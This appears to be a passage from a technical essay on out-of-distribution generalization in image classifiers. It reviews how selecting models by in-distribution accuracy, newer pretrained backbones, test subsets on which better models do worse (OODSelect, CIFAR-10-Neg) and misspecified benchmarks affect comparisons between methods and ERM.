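Teney and colleagues give two examples of studies they consider weakened by selection on ID accuracy. *Back-to-Bones* (Angarano and colleagues, 2022) compared image backbones and found that modern architectures surpassed domain generalization methods. According to Teney and colleagues, the study kept only the models with the highest ID accuracy and trained every model for the same large number of epochs, even though robustness often declines during fine-tuning. The other example is *Spawrious* (Lynch and colleagues, 2023), the benchmark already mentioned, on which every method had nearly the same ID accuracy.

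The criticism is that selecting models by ID accuracy is circular. Discarding every model with lower ID accuracy presupposes that such models aren't worth having. The remaining results can't show whether ID and OOD accuracy go together, or reveal a method whose benefit requires giving up some ID accuracy.

This criticism is right about claims of correlation, but it is less damaging to comparisons between methods, which can answer two different questions. Suppose ERM has 90% ID accuracy and 60% OOD accuracy. A new method has the same accuracies with a weak penalty, and 88% and 68% with a strong one. Selecting by ID validation accuracy picks the weak penalty, so the two methods tie at 60% OOD accuracy. A researcher who concludes that the method can't improve OOD accuracy is wrong, because the strong penalty raises it by 8 points. But the tie is correct for a developer who has only source data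 and selects by ID accuracy, because either method will give them 60%.

Angarano and colleagues' result therefore still holds as advice for such a developer, despite the objection. Showing that architecture matters more than training method in general would require choosing models in some other way.

DomainBed avoids most of the problem because it reports oracle results next to those from ID validation, a comparison that revealed IRM's advantage on Colored MNIST. But oracle selection considers only the final checkpoint of each run, and Teney and colleagues found some of their clearest trade-offs between ID and OOD performance across the epochs of a single run. If a method does best early in training, neither of DomainBed's selection rules is likely to reveal it.

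The example also shows why Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz want every new method to come with a selection rule. An 8-point advantage that requires target labels is of no use to a developer who has none. For Colored MNIST, nobody has offered a convincing rule that works without target labels, and the one that Lyu and colleagues tested hardly helped.

### Newer backbones

DomainBed used a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. Many developers now start from CLIP or from DINOv2, a family of networks that Meta trained on unlabeled images, and ERM does very well with both. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) trained linear classifiers on CLIP and DINOv2 features with pooled ERM and measured average accuracy on PACS.

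| Backbone | Small or base model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 95.0 (ViT-B/32) | 98.6 (ViT-L/14) |
| DINOv2 | 87.6 (ViT-S/14) | 96.1 (ViT-L/14) |

ERM with the ResNet-50 had averaged 85.7% on PACS in DomainBed, and the best of the eight other methods had averaged 86.0%. The experiments aren't directly comparable, but changing the backbone did far more than changing the training method. With CLIP's largest model, even a perfect method could add only 1.4 points. The paper's own method, which gives the classifier information about the domain, improved on ERM in most configurations, but it helped little or not at all with the largest models.

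*Domain Generalization via Text-Anchored Information Bottleneck* (2026) found the same tendency across a wider set of backbones. Its baseline is linear probing, which trains only a linear classifier on top of the unchanged pretrained network. Where this baseline was strong, the advantage of other leading methods often shrank to nearly zero or became negative, as with MIRO on a Swin transformer and RISE on DINOv2. The paper reports that its own method kept a clear margin on every backbone. New methods usually do well in the papers that introduce them, so an independent comparison would carry more weight. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) cites DomainBed's result as the reason for its own such comparison, on models that combine several kinds of input.

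*Harmonizing and Merging Source Models for CLIP-based Domain Generalization* (2025) concludes that domain generalization techniques remain essential even with a stronger backbone. It trains separate models on the source domains and merges them. With a CLIP ViT-B/16, this averaged 79.0% on PACS, VLCS, Office-Home, Terra Incognita and DomainNet, ahead of all the methods in its comparison. The paper also argues from a ResNet-50 result, in which the method scored 8.4 points higher than CLIP without fine-tuning. This is weaker evidence, because ordinary ERM on the source data might have produced part of that gain.

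The standard datasets may also have become too easy to show whether other methods outperform ERM. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) found that the domains in these benchmarks are close together. CLIP already classifies their images accurately without fine-tuning, possibly because its training data included some of them or similar ones. If so, a tie between ERM and another method would be weak evidence of how either would perform on an unfamiliar domain. The paper therefore fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet and tested it on a broader range of datasets, with larger visual shifts and different classes.

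## Parts of a test set where better models do worse

DomainBed reports one average accuracy for each target domain, which can hide pictures that better models get wrong more often. In *Deconstructing Distributions*, Kaplun, Ghosh and colleagues (2022) looked for such pictures by examining pictures individually.

They trained networks and recorded how often networks at each level of overall accuracy classified a given picture correctly. Let $f_p$ be a randomly trained network with overall accuracy $p$. The accuracy profile of a picture $x$ with label $y$ is

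$$A_{x,y}(p) = P\left(f_p(x) = y\right).$$

On some pictures, a network's chance of being right matches its overall accuracy, so networks with 70% accuracy get the picture right about 70% of the time. Other pictures are easy for every network or hard for every network. On a fourth kind, networks with higher overall accuracy do worse over part of the accuracy range. For example, a picture labelled "Dalmatian" also contains a soccer ball. Only the more accurate networks detect the ball, which makes them less likely to give the correct label.

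Kaplun and colleagues collected 1,000 pictures with falling profiles into a test set called CIFAR-10-Neg. The pictures come from CINIC-10, which has the same ten classes as CIFAR-10. Mislabelled pictures would also have falling profiles, because a better network's predictions match wrong labels less often. To filter these out, the researchers kept only pictures that a CLIP model fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 classified correctly. They then trained several ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and chose the 100 pictures in each class whose profiles fell the most.

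As the networks' accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 60% to 80%, their accuracy on CIFAR-10-Neg fell by about 20 percentage points. DenseNet-121 networks, which were not used to choose the pictures, showed the same fall. Yet Miller and colleagues had found that accuracy on the full set of CINIC-10's ImageNet pictures rose with CIFAR-10 accuracy along an almost perfect line.

Kaplun and colleagues prove that better models can't do worse on any picture if each model has a single level of skill, as Recht and colleagues assume when they explain the trend line.

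CIFAR-10-Neg matters less for choosing a model to deploy, because networks with 60% to 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 are far from fully trained and a developer would normally compare networks above 90%. Pretraining also removed the reversal. CLIP models and networks pretrained on ImageNet did better on CIFAR-10-Neg as they improved on CIFAR-10. The CLIP models had an unfair advantage, since the filter kept only pictures that one CLIP model classified correctly, but the ImageNet networks did not have this advantage.

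### Searching a benchmark for a falling trend

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched standard benchmarks for larger subsets of this kind. Their method, OODSelect, starts from a table with one row for each of $N$ models and one column for each of $d$ target examples. The entry $Z_{ij}$ is 1 if model $i$ classifies example $j$ correctly and 0 otherwise. A subset is a list of choices $s_j$, each 1 or 0, and model $i$'s accuracy on it is

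$$a_i(s) = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{d} s_j Z_{ij}}{\sum_{j=1}^{d} s_j}.$$

For a fixed size $S$, OODSelect looks for the subset on which ID and OOD accuracy have the lowest Pearson correlation across models, after the probit transform:

$$\min_{s}\ \mathrm{corr}\left(\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{ID}}),\ \Phi^{-1}(a(s))\right) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{j=1}^{d} s_j = S.$$

There are too many subsets to try them all, so Salaudeen and colleagues let each $s_j$ take any value between 0 and 1, add a penalty $\lambda\left(S - \sum_j s_j\right)^2$ for deviating from the target size $S$, and adjust the values by gradient descent.

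This search doesn't always find the subset with the most negative correlation. On Camelyon17's fourth hospital, it reached a correlation of −0.91 with 1,000 patches, 0.07 with 2,500 and −0.99 with 5,000. A random half of the 5,000 patches would almost certainly have had a more negative correlation than the 2,500 it chose, so the search may have missed larger subsets on which better models do worse.

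There are so many possible subsets that some will show a falling trend by chance for any given group of models. Salaudeen and colleagues guarded against this by splitting the models at random. They used 60% to choose the subset, 20% to choose among versions of the search, and the last 20% to calculate the correlations they report. Each dataset had between 710 and 4,200 models. The image models ranged from AlexNet to vision transformers, some pretrained and some trained from scratch.

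### A rising whole with a falling part

Overall accuracy can hide a subset on which better models do worse. Suppose a wildlife camera test set has 700 daylight pictures and 300 infrared ones, and three models have these accuracies in percent.

| Model | ID accuracy | Daylight pictures | Infrared pictures | All 1,000 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 60 | 50 | 57 |
| B | 85 | 70 | 40 | 61 |
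| C | 90 | 80 | 30 | 65 |

The correlation with ID accuracy is 1 on the whole test set and −1 on the infrared pictures. In general, let $q$ be the share of pictures in the falling part. If accuracy falls there by $v$ points for each point of ID accuracy and rises by $u$ points on the rest, the slope for the whole set is

$$(1-q)\,u - q\,v.$$

In this example, the slope is 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.8. It turns negative once infrared pictures make up more than half of the set. At a site where they make up 60%, the three models would score 54%, 52% and 50%. A developer who chose C would have a regret of 4 points there, compared with zero on the benchmark.

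*Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* describes a test set as a mixture of easy and hard images. In this mixture, better classifiers are more accurate on both kinds of image, so changing the proportions can never reverse the order of two classifiers.

### How large the falling subsets are

Salaudeen and colleagues trained models on three camera locations from Terra Incognita and tested them on the fourth. The correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy was 0.89 over all 6,122 images, but −0.77 over a selected 1,000. They also trained models on four chest X-ray collections to detect whether an image showed any abnormal finding, and tested them on a fifth, MIMIC-CXR. The correlation was 0.86 over all 71,433 images but negative over a subset of 55,000, for which they report −0.60 beside their plot and −0.46 in their full results.

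They call a correlation weak if it is between −0.3 and 0.3. The table shows the largest subset on which they found a Pearson correlation of −0.3 or lower, with values from the full results. The Spearman's rho columns matter more for ranking.

| Target data | Examples | Pearson, all | Rho, all | Largest falling subset | Pearson, subset | Rho, subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, MIMIC-CXR | 71,433 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 55,000 (77%) | −0.46 | −0.32 |
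| CivilComments, toxic comments | 52,823 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 25,000 (47%) | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Camelyon17, fifth hospital | 146,722 | 0.80 | 0.48 | 60,000 (41%) | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| VLCS, LabelMe photographs | 2,656 | 0.95 | 0.61 | 800 (30%) | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Camelyon17, fourth hospital | 129,838 | 0.99 | 0.81 | 35,000 (27%) | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Terra Incognita, fourth location | 6,122 | 0.89 | 0.60 | 1,500 (25%) | −0.40 | −0.54 |
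| PACS, sketches | 3,929 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 250 (6%) | −0.30 | 0.35 |

Salaudeen and colleagues report that outliers don't drive their results, because Spearman's rho gives similar trends. It does for the X-rays and the toxic comments. But at Camelyon17's fifth hospital, rho is positive on the largest falling subset, so models with higher ID accuracy still tend to rank higher there. A handful of very weak models that do well on the selected patches could make the Pearson correlation negative while rho stays positive, and a developer would discard such models anyway. A smaller subset of 15,000 patches at that hospital does reverse the order, with a rho of −0.71. On PACS, rho is negative only for subsets of 10 and 20 sketches. On the 1,000 pictures from Terra Incognita, the Pearson correlation is −0.77 but rho is only −0.22.

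The size of a falling subset can also overstate how many images better models do worse on. Suppose that, as ID accuracy rises from 70% to 90%, accuracy falls from 60% to 40% on 10,000 X-rays and stays at 95% on another 40,000. Accuracy on all 50,000 then falls from 88% to 84%, and its correlation with ID accuracy is still −1, even though accuracy doesn't change on four fifths of the images. OODSelect searches for the lowest correlation at a given size, so as the subset grows, it has to include images on which accuracy stays flat or even rises. The 55,000 X-rays therefore probably include many on which better models do no worse.

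The example also shows that the loss can be small even when the correlation is near −1. Choosing the model with the highest ID accuracy lowers accuracy on the 50,000 images by 4 points. Salaudeen and colleagues report correlations rather than selection regret, so it isn't clear how much accuracy a developer would lose on the real subsets.

### What the controls rule out

All but the smallest random subsets kept the rising trend of the full test set. A random 1,000 pictures from Terra Incognita had a correlation of 0.89. So the falling trend comes from which examples OODSelect chose, and because it also appears in held-out models, it isn't just noise in the models used to choose them.

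Salaudeen and colleagues also tested the examples that the models misclassified most often, to check whether OODSelect was just finding hard or mislabelled ones. On these, the correlation was usually near zero. This control is weak for small subsets, because if every model gets every example wrong, accuracy doesn't vary and the correlation can't be anything but zero. It is more convincing for larger subsets. With 30,000 X-rays, the correlation was −0.99 for the selected images, 0.26 for the most misclassified and 0.85 for random ones.

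The same control gave the opposite result at Camelyon17's fifth hospital, where the 2,500 most misclassified patches had a rho of −0.74 and the 2,500 that OODSelect chose had a rho of 0.26. Hard or mislabelled patches could therefore explain a good part of the reversal. Unlike Kaplun and colleagues, Salaudeen and colleagues didn't filter out doubtful labels. Label errors in the training data are another possible cause, since Sanyal and colleagues showed that when models memorize such errors, OOD accuracy can fall as ID accuracy rises.

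A random split of the models puts similar architectures on both sides, and these may make similar mistakes. Salaudeen and colleagues repeated the test using different architecture families for choosing and testing, such as ResNets for one and vision transformers for the other. On the X-rays, the falling trend weakened but didn't disappear.

The falling trend depends on training with the source data. For vision-language models that classified the images without fine-tuning, correlations on the selected subsets were positive, between 0.62 and 1.00. Salaudeen and colleagues warn against interpreting this as robustness, because the source and the selected examples may both be out-of-distribution for such models, or both in-distribution.

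### What the selected examples have in common

If the pictures on which better models do worse are of a recognizable kind, a developer can ask whether the model will be used on many like them. In Terra Incognita, OODSelect selected partly hidden bobcats and infrared shots, and tended to leave out pictures that resemble the training data, such as a bobcat in the middle of the frame in daylight.

The X-rays come with patient records. Images that show "other" pleural conditions (conditions of the lining around the lungs) make up 68% of the subset and 61% of the full set, which implies that they make up just under 40% of the images left out of the subset. The subset also differs from the full set in patients' sex and race and in how many patients have support devices.

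The share of patients with no finding is almost the same in both, 39% and 38%. This helps rule out the possibility that models with higher ID accuracy merely report findings more readily. If that were the explanation, they would do worse on healthy patients and better on sick ones, and OODSelect would have picked mostly healthy patients.

Most of the other datasets have no such records. Salaudeen and colleagues tried using AI models to describe how the selected pictures differ from the rest, but they say the results weren't robust. For PACS, the descriptions included "extreme weather conditions", even though every target picture is a sketch.

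They also selected subsets of different sizes independently and found that these overlapped far more than random ones would. They take this as evidence that the subsets are coherent. But every search used the same table of right and wrong answers, so the searches would probably pick many of the same examples even if those examples had nothing visible in common.

Selecting unfamiliar images doesn't reliably find subsets where better models do worse, either. When Salaudeen and colleagues selected the target examples farthest from the source data in CLIP's feature space, the correlation between in-distribution accuracy and accuracy on those examples was often positive, sometimes more so than for random subsets.

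### Whether a deployment would meet such a subset

OODSelect uses target labels to make the correlation as low as possible. Its results show that reversals exist inside a benchmark, but not how often a developer would run into one. For a hospital whose patients resemble those in MIMIC-CXR, the relevant figure is the rho of 0.84 on the full set, so validation accuracy ranks these models well.

None of the controls settles this, because Salaudeen and colleagues held out models but not images. A stricter test would use half of the images to find a description of the selected ones, such as "infrared images", and then check whether better models also do worse on the infrared images in the other half. If they did, the warning would apply to any site with many night-time animals. If the selected images share no feature that also predicts this pattern in new images, it's hard to think of a deployment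 that would consist mainly of such images.

Salaudeen and colleagues argue that a correlation can be spurious even if it holds in aggregate, because average accuracy is too narrow a measure when the errors fall on particular people. For example, occupation may be correlated with gender in both the training data and the target data. A model that uses this correlation will look accurate on average while treating some people worse. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds matters for the same reason, even if the mix of examples never changes.

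Salaudeen and colleagues write in their preprint that the positive correlation seen on benchmarks is often an artifact of aggregation, but in the conference abstract they write only that it can be. The weaker claim fits the evidence better, because the subset of PACS on which better models do worse is so small.

### Benchmarks that can't reward ignoring a spurious feature

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, make the broader criticism that many popular benchmarks don't contain a shift that would make spurious features harmful. They call a benchmark misspecified if a model that uses every correlation in the training data still does well on the target. ERM often does best on popular benchmarks, as Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found with DomainBed, but if the criticism is right, this doesn't show that spurious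 features do little harm.

Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), an article about this research, gives a medical example. In one set of X-rays, many of the patients with a collapsed lung already had a chest tube, which doctors insert after diagnosis to treat it. A model could learn to look for the tube and then miss patients who haven't been treated yet. If tubes are just as common in the test hospital's X-rays, that model will score well, and a method that ignores tubes will look worse.

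For a benchmark to reward ignoring the spurious feature, a model that uses only core features has to beat, on the target, a model that uses both:

$$\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{OOD}}(f_{\mathrm{core}}) > \mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{OOD}}(f_{\mathrm{both}}).$$

This requires more than a weaker spurious correlation. Suppose two classes, $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, are equally common, and two features each equal $y$ plus independent normal noise with variance 1. On the target, the core feature stays the same, while the spurious one becomes $\nu y$ plus the same noise. The best classifier on source data predicts the sign of the two features' sum. Its accuracy on the target is $\Phi((1+\nu)/\sqrt{2})$, compared with $\Phi(1)$ for the core feature alone.

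| Strength $\nu$ of the spurious feature | Accuracy, core only | Accuracy, both features |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (source) | 84.1 | 92.1 |
| 0.7 | 84.1 | 88.5 |
| 0.2 | 84.1 | 80.2 |
| 0 | 84.1 | 76.0 |
| −1 | 84.1 | 50.0 |

The core-only model outperforms the model with both features only if $\nu$ is below $\sqrt{2}-1$, or about 0.41. At 0.7, a method that removed the spurious feature would score more than 4 points below ERM. The benchmark still looks like a proper test of robustness, because the shift lowers the accuracy of the model with both features by almost 4 points.

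Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues derive general conditions under which a shift can reveal reliance on spurious features, and show that ID and OOD accuracy shouldn't have a strong positive correlation when these conditions hold. They therefore treat such a correlation as a sign that a dataset is misspecified. They found it in most of the leading datasets they examined, including image datasets from DomainBed and WILDS. By this standard, we can't use ERM's ties with other methods on those datasets to judge whether the methods remove spurious features.

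However, a rising line is an imperfect sign because it also depends on the pool of models, and whether a dataset passes the test can depend on how many poor models the pool includes. On Colored MNIST, ignoring colour always helps on the target, yet models that differ enough in skill can still produce a rising line, as in the earlier illustration. At Camelyon17's fifth hospital, the correlation was 0.80 in the wider pool used for OODSelect, compared with about 0.63 among the models that Miller and colleagues trained from scratch.

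*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) makes a similar distinction between datasets using a different approach. It contrasts Colored MNIST, CelebA and Waterbirds, where the spurious signal is simple and shifts strongly, with DomainBed, where the shifts are subtler and more complex. It also reports that the amount of training data affects how well a benchmark separates methods. On a version of Colored MNIST with 500 training examples, ERM reached 69% on the target, IRM 72% and a model trained on grey images 82%. With 2,000 examples, the figures were 90%, 91% and 93%, so the gap between the lowest and highest fell from 13 percentage points to 3.

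### The case for keeping benchmarks with a rising line

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues recommend that researchers give priority to benchmarks where out-of-distribution accuracy does not rise with in-distribution accuracy. This is sensible for comparing methods meant to remove spurious features. In a later abstract of *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, they suggest looking for data in which an outside event, such as a pandemic, has changed the correlations. They also warn that averaging over datasets can hide how much results vary, as the DomainBed averages with and without Colored MNIST illustrate.

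It would be a mistake to judge validation accuracy without the benchmarks on which OOD accuracy rises with ID accuracy. If researchers kept only datasets on which ID accuracy ranks models badly, they couldn't estimate how often it ranks them well. New cameras, later satellite images and product reviews are realistic targets whether or not relying on spurious features lowers accuracy on them. A method can also help with a shift that has little to do with such features, for instance by recognizing sketches better, and a benchmark on which the two accuracies rise together can measure that improvement.

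Salaudeen and colleagues propose that researchers keep the full test sets and also report results on the subsets where better models do worse, and they have published the subsets they found. But comparisons on those subsets would favour models unlike the ones that OODSelect used to choose them. CLIP's perfect score on CIFAR-10-Neg is an extreme case, because the filter guaranteed it. A new training method could improve results on a selected subset just by making different mistakes from the original models, without relying any less on spurious features. Researchers would want to see the same gain on new examples of the same kind, such as new infrared pictures, before crediting the method with robustness.
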